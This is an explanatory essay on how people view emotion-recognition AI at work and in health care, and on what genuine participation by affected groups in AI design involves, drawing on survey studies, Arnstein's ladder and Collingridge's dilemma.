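These figures count what people thought to mention. Only 3.5 percent wrote that they would refuse, but nobody was asked whether they would, so others might refuse too. More than a quarter of the answers came from the extra sample, so the percentages aren't estimates for the US workforce.

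The 32 percent of respondents who saw no benefit to themselves dispute the assumption that data subjects benefit. They answered just after reading 28 scenarios in which software had a helpful-sounding purpose, which should have made benefits easy to think of. That order also makes the benefits other respondents named less impressive, since many resemble the purposes in the scenarios. The scenarios mentioned no risks, so respondents had to think of their concerns themselves.

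Still, some of the hopes were specific. One respondent thought a system might notice a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder before they did, so they could act sooner. Another wanted software to alert his employers when he was burnt out. A transgender woman looking for work thought the software might help her if it avoided employers' human biases. Many of these hopes depended on how the employer behaved, and one respondent said the software could help "if employers are fair and understanding".

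Other answers challenge the remaining assumptions. One man worried that an employer would think someone suicidal because "a system saw them make a weird facial expression". Another respondent doubted that any training set could "cover the full gamut of human emotions", which is a problem for any fixed list of emotions. A respondent who had lived with anxiety and depression pointed out that "these things may have nothing to do with my work". A disabled respondent expected to spend a great deal of energy on masking "even when alone in my office", an expectation that a developer could not have learned about from experiments on facial expressions. Masking means performing neurotypical behaviour that doesn't come naturally, and if it failed, the software might flag the respondent constantly.

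### Purpose, trust and health care

In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, a manuscript under review, Roemmich and Andalibi analysed the ratings from the same survey, comparing a representative sample of 300 people with 385 people from minority groups. Respondents generally judged the scenarios unfavourably, but their ratings varied with the purpose. At work, they were more positive about group-level mental health support, improving the organisation's mental health resources, and safety, and more negative about medical diagnosis. A call centre would probably meet less resistance if it used emotion recognition to learn that its night shift was exhausted than if it told a supervisor which agent was depressed.

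Respondents were mostly unfavourable even though every scenario assumed that people had consented and that their information would stay confidential, two of the safeguards an operator is most likely to offer. Their trust in employers and health care providers also influenced their judgements, and so did how sensitive they considered emotional information. An operator whose staff already distrust it is therefore unlikely to win them over with a better consent form. One respondent in the workplace analysis called employees' consent "largely illusory", given how much control employers already have.

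It is less clear whether people mind some inputs more than others. The manuscript is inconsistent about whether respondents were more uncomfortable with facial or speech-based recognition. Alexis Shore Ingber and co-authors asked about inputs directly for a 2025 paper, and Own Your AI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale of sensitivity. Facial expressions scored 5.44, voice 5.38 and written words 5.32. Precise location scored highest, at 5.68, and a person's general surroundings lowest, at 4.78. These figures come from a vendor's summary and may not be exact, but if they are roughly right, replacing the camera with a microphone would reassure hardly anyone. According to the same summary, respondents were most concerned about data brokers, future employers and governments receiving the results.

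Roemmich and Andalibi found that respondents took a more negative view of all but one of the health care purposes, even though those purposes fitted the aims of health care, which patients and clinicians share. *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare* (Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues, 2024) examines 395 written answers about that setting, in which hopes and fears mirrored each other. Respondents hoped the software might improve diagnosis, identify people at risk of harming themselves or others, and help everyone involved to understand a patient's mental health. They also feared it might make diagnosis less accurate and more biased, raise false alarms about people who weren't at risk, and give those involved information they could misuse, which could harm the patient's privacy and access to care.

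Some respondents thought that emotion recognition could help people disclose things they find hard to talk about. Others feared that it would leave patients with less say in their own care, or none. The same software could do both. A patient who can't bring herself to mention her panic attacks may be glad if the software raises them, but one who wanted to wait until she trusted her therapist would lose that choice.

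### When the software is right

Making emotion recognition more accurate does not help people who object to its correct results. *Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies*, which summarizes a research project on people subject to these systems, reports that they found accurate inferences uncomfortable and saw them as a threat to their agency. They wanted designs that offered privacy and ambiguity.

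The written answers about work suggest several reasons people might object to accurate emotion recognition, most obviously that it could reveal something that puts them at risk. A Black woman with several mental health conditions wrote that employers discriminate against people like her even though it's illegal, and that "I can't afford to take that chance". Software that wrongly reported no condition would be better for her than accurate software. Another respondent said she would fake a smile to hide her mental state from her employer, which would not work against more accurate software.

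Some harm comes from the monitoring itself and could occur even if every result were correct and nobody looked at it. One respondent with multiple health conditions expected that knowing about the analysis "would ironically have a negative effect on my mental health".

Another respondent worried that accurate software might make people "aware of their true emotions at an inconvenient setting". For example, an agent whose father is in hospital may get through her shift by not thinking about him, and a correct alert would remind her of him.

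A fifth of respondents thought their emotions were none of their employer's business. Greater accuracy would not satisfy them, because they object to the employer reading their emotions at all.

More accurate software could also make employees put more effort into displaying the feelings that other people expect, which sociologists call emotional labour. A call-centre agent does this when she stays cheerful with a rude caller. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 US workers for *Emotion AI at Work* and found that participants saw the technology as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers concluded that it may enforce employers' expectations of emotional labour. Agents now only have to convince the caller, but if software can detect irritation beneath a polite voice, they will have to hide it better or stop feeling it.

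These people's objections are partly to their employers rather than to correct inference itself, so sending the results only to employees would help some of them. The respondent who wanted a warning of a relapse was imagining information that they could act on themselves, and many of the other hopes depended on a decent employer. The change would also reassure the woman who feared discrimination, if she believed that her employer wouldn't see the results. But it wouldn't help the person whose health suffers from being analysed, or the one who would rather not know until she gets home. It would also leave the employer with much less reason to buy the product.

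Another reply is that a correct result may protect somebody else. About a tenth of respondents mentioned safety as a benefit, and the survey's definition of an emotional state included fatigue and attentiveness. A lorry driver may dislike an alarm that sounds when he is falling asleep, but the safety of the people in the car ahead matters more. An operator is therefore justified in overriding an objection to accurate inference if there is evidence that the result will prevent a serious harm. A fast-food chain that scores its workers' friendliness doesn't have a comparable reason.

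These studies don't show how many people would object to emotion recognition even if it were accurate. In the workplace answers, more people raised privacy (50.9 percent) than wrong results (36 percent), which suggests that errors are not the main worry. But the two groups overlap, and some people who wrote "privacy" may have been thinking of false information about them. Corvite and colleagues argue from the written answers that greater accuracy could worsen both the loss of privacy and the emotional labour. They did not test this, because their scenarios varied the purpose and the input but not the accuracy. A better test would tell half the respondents that the software is right 60 percent of the time and the other half 99 percent. If people only minded errors, the second group should be much more comfortable.

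### British views on manipulation

Accurate results can also help someone else influence the data subject. Bakir, Laffer and colleagues (2024), in *On manipulation by emotional AI*, studied this concern in the UK with ten focus groups and then a national survey. They define manipulation as undermining people's freedom to choose, reflect and deliberate.

The 46 focus group participants included separate groups of younger adults, adults over 65, disabled people and people from ethnic minorities. Since few people have a clear picture of emotion recognition, the researchers used design fiction, a method in which participants follow a story set in a plausible near future and make choices in it. At one point, the main character considers buying a toy dinosaur for a friend's child. The toy detects the child's speech and facial expressions, responds with roars and grunts, and sends data to the parents.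 Participants then saw a five-star and a one-star review, so they had a good and a bad outcome to discuss.

Many participants liked some things about the toy. One said children would enjoy getting a reaction from it, and another thought it "a decent substitute" when parents are busy. But participants in all four categories also worried about manipulation. Ron, from one of the older groups, suspected that the company would use the toy to detect when a child struggled with reading and then sell the parents another product. His objection assumes that the toy can detect this difficulty. Others expected the toy to make parents feel inadequate or to alarm anxious parents.

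The researchers say they took care to avoid dystopian framings, but they quote a moderator who asked one group the leading question of whether adding emotional data to Facebook's profiling would "make it worse". They also spoke only to adults, although the data subject in the toy scenario is a child.

In the national survey of 2,068 people, large majorities said they were concerned about manipulation through social media and through emotional toys. The result on toys is more useful. The social media question described deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of people, and automated accounts that amplify messages. It didn't mention measuring emotions, so the answers reflect attitudes to fake content more than attitudes to emotion recognition.

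### Differences between groups

Andalibi and Ingber surveyed nearly 600 people in the US about emotion recognition in 11 contexts, including the workplace, job interviews, border control, cars and children's toys. Comfort was low in all of them, though highest in health care, according to *Feeling unheard* (2025), a summary from the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI). People were somewhat more comfortable with systems that detect happiness and surprise than with other uses, but they were still generally uneasy.

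The summary states that marginalised communities, "such as minorities and individuals with disabilities", were significantly less comfortable. A few paragraphs later, it reports that people of colour were generally more comfortable than white respondents, except in contexts such as public spaces and job interviews. The second statement is more specific and contradicts the first on race.

A related survey about AI in general found a similar split. In *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (2025), Oliver Haimson, who led the study, writes that nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes. Transgender and disabled people were also more negative than others, particularly disabled people who are neurodivergent or have mental health conditions. Black participants were more positive than white participants. UMSI's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical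 of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the survey of 742 people as nationally representative, but Haimson explains that it combined a representative sample with extra participants from minority groups. The survey did not directly measure attitudes to emotion recognition. Its results make the finding on race in Andalibi and Ingber's survey seem less likely to be due to chance, though the same research group worked on both.

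Nobody yet has a good explanation for why people of colour would be more comfortable. They may be comparing the software with biased people. A Black woman in the workplace survey hoped that it might get past "the common problems of discrimination". But if this were the main reason, people of colour should be especially comfortable with software in job interviews, where they might otherwise face a prejudiced interviewer, and job interviews are one of the exceptions. Another possibility is that people who have trouble getting care value anything that might provide it. This fits the results of Roemmich and Andalibi, whose minority sample had more privacy concerns overall but was more positive about purposes that could improve support and access to care. It doesn't explain greater comfort with emotion recognition in cars or toys. Haimson suggests a "pragmatic or hopeful openness" to technology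 among Black participants and calls for interviews to find out more.

The workplace survey doesn't show whether marginalised people are more likely to reject emotion recognition. People with a marginalised identity made up 71.7 percent of the respondents who saw no benefit in it, but they also made up 79.4 percent of those who mentioned early detection of health conditions and 82.6 percent of those who hoped for more support. The paper also counts all women as marginalised in one passage and leaves them out in another. Corvite and colleagues didn't set out to compare groups, and their percentages shouldn't be used to do so.

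A developer consulting "marginalised users" should not treat them as if they shared one opinion. A panel of mostly autistic people may well reach a different conclusion from a panel of Black patients, and averaging their answers would not represent either group's view. An operator also should not take people's comfort with the software in one setting as permission to use it in another.

### Imagined systems and real ones

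Most of these respondents judged systems they had never knowingly used. Many people may not know such systems exist, according to Georgia Tech (2025). Its researchers have run workshops where people try the technology before discussing it. Respondents who imagine that the technology can read minds may be too frightened of the real product or too impressed by it.

The scenarios may also have described more favourable conditions than people face in practice. They stated a beneficial purpose and assumed consent and confidentiality, whereas a call-centre agent may have no reliable information about any of these. On the other hand, people sometimes get used to technologies that bothered them at first. Corvite and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to behave much as they predict in vignette studies, but accept that nobody can be sure this holds for a technology this new.

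In a study that Andalibi describes in Interactions, researchers interviewed 14 US job seekers who had gone through interviews that used emotion recognition, often by recording their answers on video. They complained about much the same things as people who had only read scenarios, such as inaccurate and discriminatory results, the sale or leaking of their data, and having to display emotions in ways that felt unnatural. Some thought the systems would expect women to smile more. The only thing they appreciated was being able to do the interview remotely and in their own time, which doesn't require AI.

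This agreement is some evidence that the fears in the larger surveys are realistic, at least for hiring. Fourteen people are too few to show how common the problems are, and applicants rarely learn how much a score contributed to a rejection. Their experience is also weak evidence about uses that people choose for themselves, such as a mood diary.

Another limitation is that the US research is concentrated in one group, Andalibi's, and she argues publicly that the US should regulate emotion recognition. That doesn't make her data wrong, and her group has published results that complicate its case, including the greater comfort among people of colour. But a survey by researchers more optimistic about the technology would be a valuable check, particularly if it used the same questions.

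Attitudes in other countries may differ considerably. *Facial Recognition* (2020) reports that 50 percent of Chinese respondents accepted facial recognition in public and 22 percent opposed it, compared with 35 percent and 38 percent in the US. An operator in Shanghai therefore can't assume that its staff share the views of Americans on Prolific. But the survey was about identifying people, not inferring their emotions, so the operator also can't conclude that its staff would welcome a camera that scores their mood.

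Even a favourable rating is hard to interpret. *Human-First, Please*, a study of people's views on emotion recognition in services that recommend products or music, identified "resignation" as one of its main themes, alongside "usefulness". Someone who has given up on avoiding such systems may say she is comfortable with them, and answering a survey gives her no power to change them. To tell resignation from approval, a researcher could ask whether she would switch the software off if she could do so without any disadvantage.

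## Degrees of participation, from being asked to being able to refuse

People use "participation" for everything from answering a questionnaire to holding a veto, so the clearest way to describe a project is to name the decisions participants could change and say what would have happened if they had said no. A call-centre agent who gives her opinion of emotion recognition in a survey has taken part in a decision only if her answer could change it. If a workshop covers only the dashboard's colours, agents can change only those colours, however many of them attend.

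### Arnstein's ladder

City planners debated degrees of participation long before software developers did. Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) examined US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, one of which she had advised. She defined citizen participation as citizen power, and ranked what officials called participation on eight rungs by how far citizens could determine the result. The right-hand column applies her rungs to an imaginary call centre.

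| Rung | What people get | At a call centre |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of policy and management | The agents' own organisation decides whether to have the software, and runs it |
| 7. Delegated power | Most of the votes on a plan, or a veto | Agents hold most seats on the committee that decides |
| 6. Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone | Management and agents must agree before the purchase |
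| 5. Placation | Seats from which to advise, while officials decide | Two agents join a steering group of twelve |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to give opinions | Agents answer a staff survey |
| 3. Informing | One-way information | An email announces the software |
| 2. Therapy | Activities meant to "cure" the participants | Agents who object get a course on resilience |
| 1. Manipulation | A place on a committee that exists to win support | Agents appear in the launch video as "design partners" |

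Arnstein called manipulation and therapy non-participation. Informing, consultation and placation were tokenism, and only the top three rungs gave citizens power.

Even an honest survey can mislead, because people choose among the options they know about. Poor mothers repeatedly told researchers that they wanted small playgrounds, but most didn't know what else was possible. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option. Likewise, asking agents which software features they want won't reveal that they would rather have longer breaks.

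Consultation can still change a plan. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education classes because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. Because the planners were willing to listen, the two sides agreed to replace the classes with new credit institutions.

In Philadelphia, the city asked community leaders to endorse an application of more than 400 pages at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened to protest unless they got time to change it. Their organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers. The city's agency also couldn't send a plan to the council until the two sides had settled their differences. Of the first 75 cities in the programme, only about fifteen shared significant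 power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the city to do so.

Arnstein admitted that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that officials and residents are not uniform groups. A bigger problem for AI projects is that the ladder puts each project on a single rung. Agents might write the list of emotions and still have no say in who sees the scores.

### What AI projects let people change

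*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares projects on four questions: why participation is needed, what is up for discussion, who is involved, and what form participation takes. For each question, a project can consult people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the process. A developer consults agents by asking them to rank three designs for an alert, and includes them by letting them debate the three. The developer collaborates with agents if they draw up their own designs. Agents own the process if they decide both how the project runs and what it produces. Delgado and colleagues don't claim that every project should aim for ownership.

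They then applied the questions to 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only eight let them influence the model, for instance its inputs or the threshold at which it flags a case, and eight involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values, through methods such as interviews and role-play, 57 did so only once.

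Participants could not rule out AI in any of the projects described in the 80 papers. This is partly because of how the researchers found the papers. If a community had rejected the AI, the project would probably not have produced a paper on designing it. The finding shows that the published work is about how to build AI systems and hardly ever about whether to build them, but it doesn't show that participants never stop a project.

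The researchers also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Many wanted to give participants more power but said that deadlines, funding and targets set by management got in the way. One had started with the people who were easiest to contact, and admitted that this left out the people the system was supposed to benefit.

Commercial practice looks similar. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, read guidance on responsible AI from 29 organisations, 26 of which recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision power. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, and only 11 percent gave agency for affected people as a reason for involving stakeholders. Although 32 percent said their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11 percent involved such people. Most survey participants came from Prolific, so these percentages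 are rough. None of the ten practitioners they interviewed had set a system's objectives together with users or affected non-users. The neglect of non-users matters a good deal for emotion recognition, where the people measured are often not the users.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer and more encouraging collection, catalogues 131 projects, of which 39 were community-led and only six were public consultations. People helped to formulate the problem in 85 projects, but helped to develop the model in only nine. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work, and warns that the collection is not a census. It therefore can't show how common these stronger forms of participation are.

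### What participatory design is not

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s as a way to strengthen trade unions. *Participatory Design* (Wacnik, Daly and Verma, 2024) describes an early project in which the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union worked with government researchers to investigate new workplace technology. The union and researchers proposed better planning systems and changes to how work was organised, and produced a textbook to help workers understand the technology. The term "participatory design" has since become so loose that some writers apply it to crowdsourcing.

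In user research, developers study people to make a product fit them, but the developers still make the decisions. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, practitioners mostly involved outsiders in testing prototypes (42 percent) or usability (41 percent), usually after the system's main purpose was already set.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, use the term "participation as work" for both paid annotation and the unpaid work that people do when their clicks improve a model. They want developers to recognise and pay for this labour. But paying workers does not give them a say in the design, and people who do have a say should still be paid.

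Individual consent gives a person control only over her own data. A call-center agent who can refuse analysis of her voice without penalty may have more protection than a colleague on an advisory panel, but her refusal doesn't change the emotion labels or the dashboard for anyone else. A panel of agents can approve a system, but it can't consent on behalf of callers who don't know the system exists.

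Public relations can look the most like participation, since it may involve a committee that meets regularly. According to Arnstein, federal guidelines for citizens' committees on urban renewal openly listed "public relations" among the committees' functions.

Sloane and colleagues contrast participation as work or short-term consultation with "participation as justice", a long-term partnership for mutual benefit. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes this as communities jointly deciding "if and how" developers should build a model. None of the 80 papers included a joint decision about whether to build one.

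### "Nothing about us without us"

Charlton first heard the slogan "Nothing about us without us" in South Africa in 1993, from two leaders of a disabled people's organisation. In *Nothing About Us Without Us* (1998), he explains its power in terms of "control and voice". A similar demand produced emancipatory research, in which the people being studied control the study. In *Emancipatory Research*, Oliver, a disabled academic, writes that he had concluded he was the main beneficiary of his own research on disabled people. He wanted researchers to put their skills at disabled people's disposal, for them to use as they chose.

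*Parasites, pawns and partners* (Stone and Priestley, 1996) lists six principles of this approach. Researchers should treat disability as the product of barriers in society, openly take disabled people's side instead of claiming to be objective, and only do research that has practical benefits for them. They should answer to disabled people's organisations, connect individual experiences to what disabled people have in common, and use whatever methods suit the purpose.

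People affected by emotion recognition can help direct a trial without giving up the objectivity needed to find out whether a tool works. For example, an autistic people's organisation could decide what the trial should test and what would count as success, then have independent statisticians publish the result even if it was disappointing.

Control of funding is harder to get. Oliver describes a British government research programme on disability that ranked "consumer views" second among its priorities and referred applicants to his paper on emancipatory research. The programme had spent £3.9 million on 30 projects, and no disabled people's organisation had received any of it.

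Oliver also applied these standards to one of his own books, a study of the disability movement based on interviews with about thirty activists. He judged that it met them "nearly but not quite". He and his co-author had decided whom to interview and how to analyse the results, and they kept the royalties to cover their costs. All the participants could read drafts and ask for changes, but only two took up the offer. Participants need time to use the control they are given, and some would rather spend that time on other things.

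Judging by their tools' purposes, developers who build emotion tools for autistic people rarely start from such principles. *Sensing technologies and machine learning methods for emotion recognition in autism* (2024) cites research on software that assists autistic children by recognising emotion in their speech, and on a video programme meant to improve their ability to recognise emotions. Autistic people involved before the purpose was settled might say that the difficulty lies partly with colleagues and teachers who misread them. *NeuroBridge* (2025) takes this approach, presenting a tool that uses generative AI to help neurotypical people with perspective-taking. The paper acknowledges an advisory board, but such boards range from manipulation to delegated power on Arnstein's ladder, so the term alone shows little about how much influence the members had.

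Taking the slogan seriously means involving autistic people in deciding whether the tool should exist and whose behaviour it should change, not only in testing it at the end of a project. They would preferably do this through organisations they run, with a budget for their work. They would probably disagree with each other. Some may well want software that suggests what a colleague's tone means, and a developer could build it for them without letting schools or employers impose it on autistic people who don't want it.

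Seats for disabled people in general may not be enough either. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 7* (2018) credits disabled people with a "decisive role" in drafting the UN convention on their rights. Yet UN Geneva (2018) reported that, at one of the committee's meetings that year, an organisation complained that autistic people had been absent when a text was drafted, and that the text's articles on matters such as early intervention went against their interests.

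### Hard cases

Suppose an employer invites an agent to a workshop about the software that will score her. Her attendance wouldn't show that she approves. In 14 of the 88 articles that Wacnik and colleagues reviewed, designers recruited a company's employees, who had either volunteered or come because management told them to. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) presents a questionnaire in which project teams state whether participants could refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves or their communities. An agent whose manager notices her absence could not refuse safely. If the company has already signed the contract, the workshop is at best consultation about details. It would be part of a partnership if the agents had elected their own delegates, could meet without supervisors and could block the software. Some countries require employers by law to consult workers' representatives,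 so workers there needn't wait for an invitation.

A charity that speaks for patients may know a lot about them, particularly those too ill to attend. That satisfies the argument from knowledge, but the argument from fairness is that patients themselves should have the say. The UN committee's comment, in the copy from the UN's human rights office (OHCHR, 2024), distinguishes organisations *of* disabled people from organisations *for* them. Organisations *for* disabled people provide services or advocate on their behalf, and may put their own purposes ahead of disabled people's rights. For example, a charity that runs a helpline might want emotion recognition for its own calls.

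Sharing the patients' condition doesn't make someone their representative either. When the British programme that Oliver describes set up a steering group, the only disabled person it invited was the director of the charity RADAR, whom the disability movement didn't generally accept as legitimate. A developer should ask whether anyone chose the spokesperson and, if so, who they were and whether they could replace that person. If nobody did, the charity can give expert evidence, but it can't agree to anything for the patients.

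An annotator who can flag a bad category but not remove it is mainly doing paid work, though she is also consulted to some extent. Her influence depends on what happens to the flags. She has none if nobody reads them, but if fifty flags suspend a category until the developer has reviewed it, annotators can at least pause its use. Even then, they don't represent the people in the recordings. Annotators can report that "hostile" is a hard label to apply, but the speaker would have to explain that she was talking loudly because she was deaf in one ear.

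A panel whose advice the operator must answer but need not follow belongs on the placation rung because the operator still decides, though that placement seems slightly too harsh. An operator that has to publish its reasons will find some decisions embarrassing to defend, and a union or journalist can use the reply. The panel can only complain if the reply can wait for the annual report, but it can delay the purchase if the operator must reply before buying the software. That power to delay is a weak version of the rule that residents won in Philadelphia.

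In the last case, a developer asks a language model to play the affected group. Delgado and colleagues found that projects often used stand-ins, such as teachers who role-played children, or models trained on participants' preferences. They also mention researchers who use language models to generate artificial user-research data. One problem is that people change their minds as they take part. In a project on allocating resources, many participants had very different priorities by the end, and an interviewee compared modelling their values to "trying to hit a moving target".

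Better models may reduce this problem, and a simulated agent can already help a developer notice a confusing question before real agents see it. But it can't reveal that a particular supervisor reads the scores aloud on Fridays unless somebody has supplied that information. Even a perfect simulation would only predict what the agents would decide, and an accurate election forecast doesn't replace the vote. Simulated agents also have nothing at stake and can't hold the developer to a promise or walk out. Simulation is therefore a research method, and a developer who uses it alone hasn't involved any real agents.

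### Participation-washing

Participation-washing occurs when a developer or operator presents a system as legitimate because people were consulted, although those people could change nothing. Arnstein, without using the term, wrote that participation without any redistribution of power lets those in charge claim that they considered all sides. This can leave people worse off than if nobody had asked them, since an agent who objects later will hear that her colleagues were consulted. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) warns that organisations can co-opt participation or confuse it with other activities, and calls for more attention to who mainly benefits.

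Practitioners can reasonably defend limited participation. One told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours, "but I would argue it's better than nothing". In Denver, residents improved a plan without any formal power, which supports this view. If only full control counted, most developers would probably involve nobody. Delgado and colleagues also reject all-or-nothing standards, but they point out that some participation is worse than none, for instance when it exploits participants or crowds out something more meaningful.

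The reply is right when people have limited but real influence and taking part places little burden on them. Getting rid of an alert that distracts an agent during calls is worth two paid hours of her time, provided the developer said at the start that the decision to buy the software was already made, and the operator does not later tell her union that staff have approved it.

People can also refuse to take part. The British government department behind the disability research programme belatedly offered to create a consultative group of disabled people with no role in its decisions. Disabled people declined, so the group never formed. Their refusal prevented the department from claiming their support, but it didn't get them any of the programme's money. Refusing to attend withholds legitimacy, and it works best for groups whose approval the operator needs.

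### What a project should disclose

An outsider can't tell real influence from participation-washing by counting workshops. Mushkani proposes that projects record, at a minimum, the stage at which people took part, which groups or organisations they were, which decisions they influenced, and how their input became a decision. Mushkani treats a project as insufficiently documented if it leaves out the stage, the decisions influenced or how input led to them.

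The claim "We co-designed our software with call-centre agents" would fail this test. A record that passed might show that twelve agents, chosen by their union, met four times before the company signed the contract. It might also show that they removed "hostile" from the list of emotions and stopped supervisors from seeing individual scores, because the company had agreed in advance to accept majority votes on both.

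The record should also cover what participants could not change, and what they asked for and didn't get, because a list of accepted suggestions alone would make almost any project look generous. Outsiders also need to know how participants were chosen, whether they were paid, and whether they could leave without a penalty. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects and found that researchers usually did the recruiting and often omitted many details of how they did it. Some did explain whom they had excluded, such as patients in a project on a tool for healthcare workers.

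Promises can lapse when a vendor updates its product or an operator switches to another. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) notes that governance frameworks rarely tie community input to changes in a system, and proposes a ledger that would track participation and its influence across vendors and over time. Agents could use such a ledger to check whether "hostile" had come back in the next version, but they would still need the power to have it removed. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places transparency reports that come without enforceable rights of influence in the tokenistic middle of Arnstein's ladder, alongside user surveys and one-off consultations.

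Developers and operators will usually write these records, and they have an interest in exaggerating. Mushkani's catalogue lets other people attach disputes and critical notes to an entry without overwriting it. A project could similarly publish a statement that the participants write and their organisation signs, so that no agent has to criticise her employer under her own name. If the participants changed nothing because they liked the plan, they could say so in the statement.

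## What involving people early gains and costs

A call-centre agent who joins a project before the company has chosen any software can argue against buying any. If she joins a month after launch, she can describe how the software has affected her shifts, but by then the company has signed a contract and trained its supervisors. This problem is known as Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in a 1980 book. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that while a technology is still easy to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Once the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

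### A hospital app at three moments

A hospital's stroke unit might want an app that infers low mood from patients' voices after they go home. Each patient would speak into a phone for thirty seconds a day, and a nurse would get an alert if the app inferred low mood. The purpose is decent, since depression is common after a stroke and easy to miss. But a stroke can also slur or flatten speech.

| Moment | What patients can know | What relatives can know | What clinicians can know | What the hospital can still change |
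|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone chooses the task | What recovery at home is like, and what help they want | How the patient spoke before the stroke, and what he hides from nurses | How often they miss depression, and how long treatment takes to arrange | Almost everything, including whether to have an app |
| At the prototype | How it feels to be recorded and scored, and whether a result fits the day they had | Whether they want alerts, and whether they notice low mood sooner than the app does | Whether an alert tells them anything they can act on | Who sees results, when patients record, and when the app sends an alert; with difficulty, the use of voice at all |
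| After launch | What happens after an alert, and whether they now put on a cheerful voice | Whom the app missed, and what it changed at home | How many alerts were false, and what work they pushed aside | Settings and staff instructions, cheaply; the model, the contract and the staffing, at great expense |

If a hospital consults people before building an app to detect depression, a psychologist might mention that patients already wait four months for treatment. An app that found more depressed patients would only lengthen the queue, so the hospital might decide to hire another psychologist instead. Testing the app wouldn't reveal this problem, because the app could detect low mood perfectly and patients would still wait. But patients consulted this early can only guess whether they would mind talking to a phone every day.

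People can find out how a system works for them by trying a prototype. A patient who uses one for a week may notice that it rates his mood as low every evening, when he is tired and his speech slurs. The developer can move the recording to the morning. But if the patient says he would rather have a weekly phone call from a nurse, agreeing would mean that the hospital writes off the money it has already spent on recordings and a model.

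After launch, patients know that an alert brings a call from a stranger, and some have learned to sound cheerful for thirty seconds. A daughter knows that her father stopped eating and the app never flagged him. This is much better evidence than anyone had at the start. But the hospital has reassigned the nurse who used to phone patients, and it would have to hire someone to bring back the calls.

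Collingridge's answer to the dilemma, as Genus and Stirling show, was to make decisions in small steps that people could reverse quickly and cheaply, and to continue scrutiny for as long as anyone could still debate them. People often take the dilemma instead as an argument for acting as early as possible. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost", and where nobody knew this cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs. The stroke unit could follow this advice by renting the app for three months, for twenty patients, while the nurse kept phoning. If the trial went badly, the hospital would lose three months' rent. Either way, it would pay for two services at once and give up any discount for a long contract.

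Collingridge also thought that people could avoid big mistakes by studying earlier decisions of a similar kind, even when they knew little about the new technology. Patients who have lived with other home monitoring could tell the stroke unit a good deal before it has a prototype. But Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how to make sure those people influence the decision.

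### Giving people something to react to

Having nothing to discuss at an early meeting is partly a practical problem, and researchers have tried several ways around it. The easiest is to describe the proposed tool in detail. For *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026), researchers consulted Los Angeles County residents about a proposed wildfire-risk tool before anyone had built a model. They argue that residents need a specific tool and place to respond to, because abstract values are hard to turn into design decisions. They also argue that consulting people after a prototype exists can improve usability and explanations, but may have little effect on what the tool does or which data it collects.

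Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 "participation brokers", who bring participants into machine-learning projects and turn what they say into something developers can use. The projects concerned machine learning in general, not emotion recognition. Brokers who opened with a conversation about data or automated decisions found that people couldn't see what it had to do with them, so several showed them a working model, which is more vivid. Cooper and Zafiroglu note, citing earlier research, that a demonstration can rule out the option of not using machine learning before anyone has raised it. The brokers had also started most of the projects themselves, so participants usually joined after someone had decided to have a project.

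The brokers found intended users much easier to involve than other affected people. One of them, discussing medical tools, said "We're nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development" and hoped only for more transparency. At the stroke unit, this would mean that nurses helped design the alerts without the patients whose voices trigger them. Civil society groups mostly involved people after a system was in use, to campaign about it. When brokers did involve people in preparing data, some participants grew frustrated as the conversation narrowed from their problems to the formats a model required.

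Cooper and Zafiroglu spoke to brokers, not participants. They looked for projects that other researchers admired for their collaborative approach, so ordinary projects probably do worse.

Researchers at Georgia Tech have used demonstrations for emotion recognition. In an early study, described in *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues gave people a simple web form to use in their daily lives for about a week, then interviewed them. Participants criticised the technology and discussed what made it inaccurate. A web form costs far less than a product, and after using one for a week people can talk about particular days instead of a hypothetical system.

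In 2025, Georgia Tech researchers held workshops across Atlanta in which people tried a system that read their faces. Most commercial systems are proprietary, so the researchers built their own and trained it on a widely used set of labelled faces. In a demonstration, it rated one researcher's expression as 82.35 percent surprise, 11.42 percent disgust, 6.1 percent neutral and 0.13 percent happy. Participants answered questions about using the system, then drew or modelled in clay how they imagined the future of emotion recognition. Many challenged the basic idea that an expression alone reveals an emotion. They also pointed out that what counts as an appropriate expression varies with culture, age and setting.

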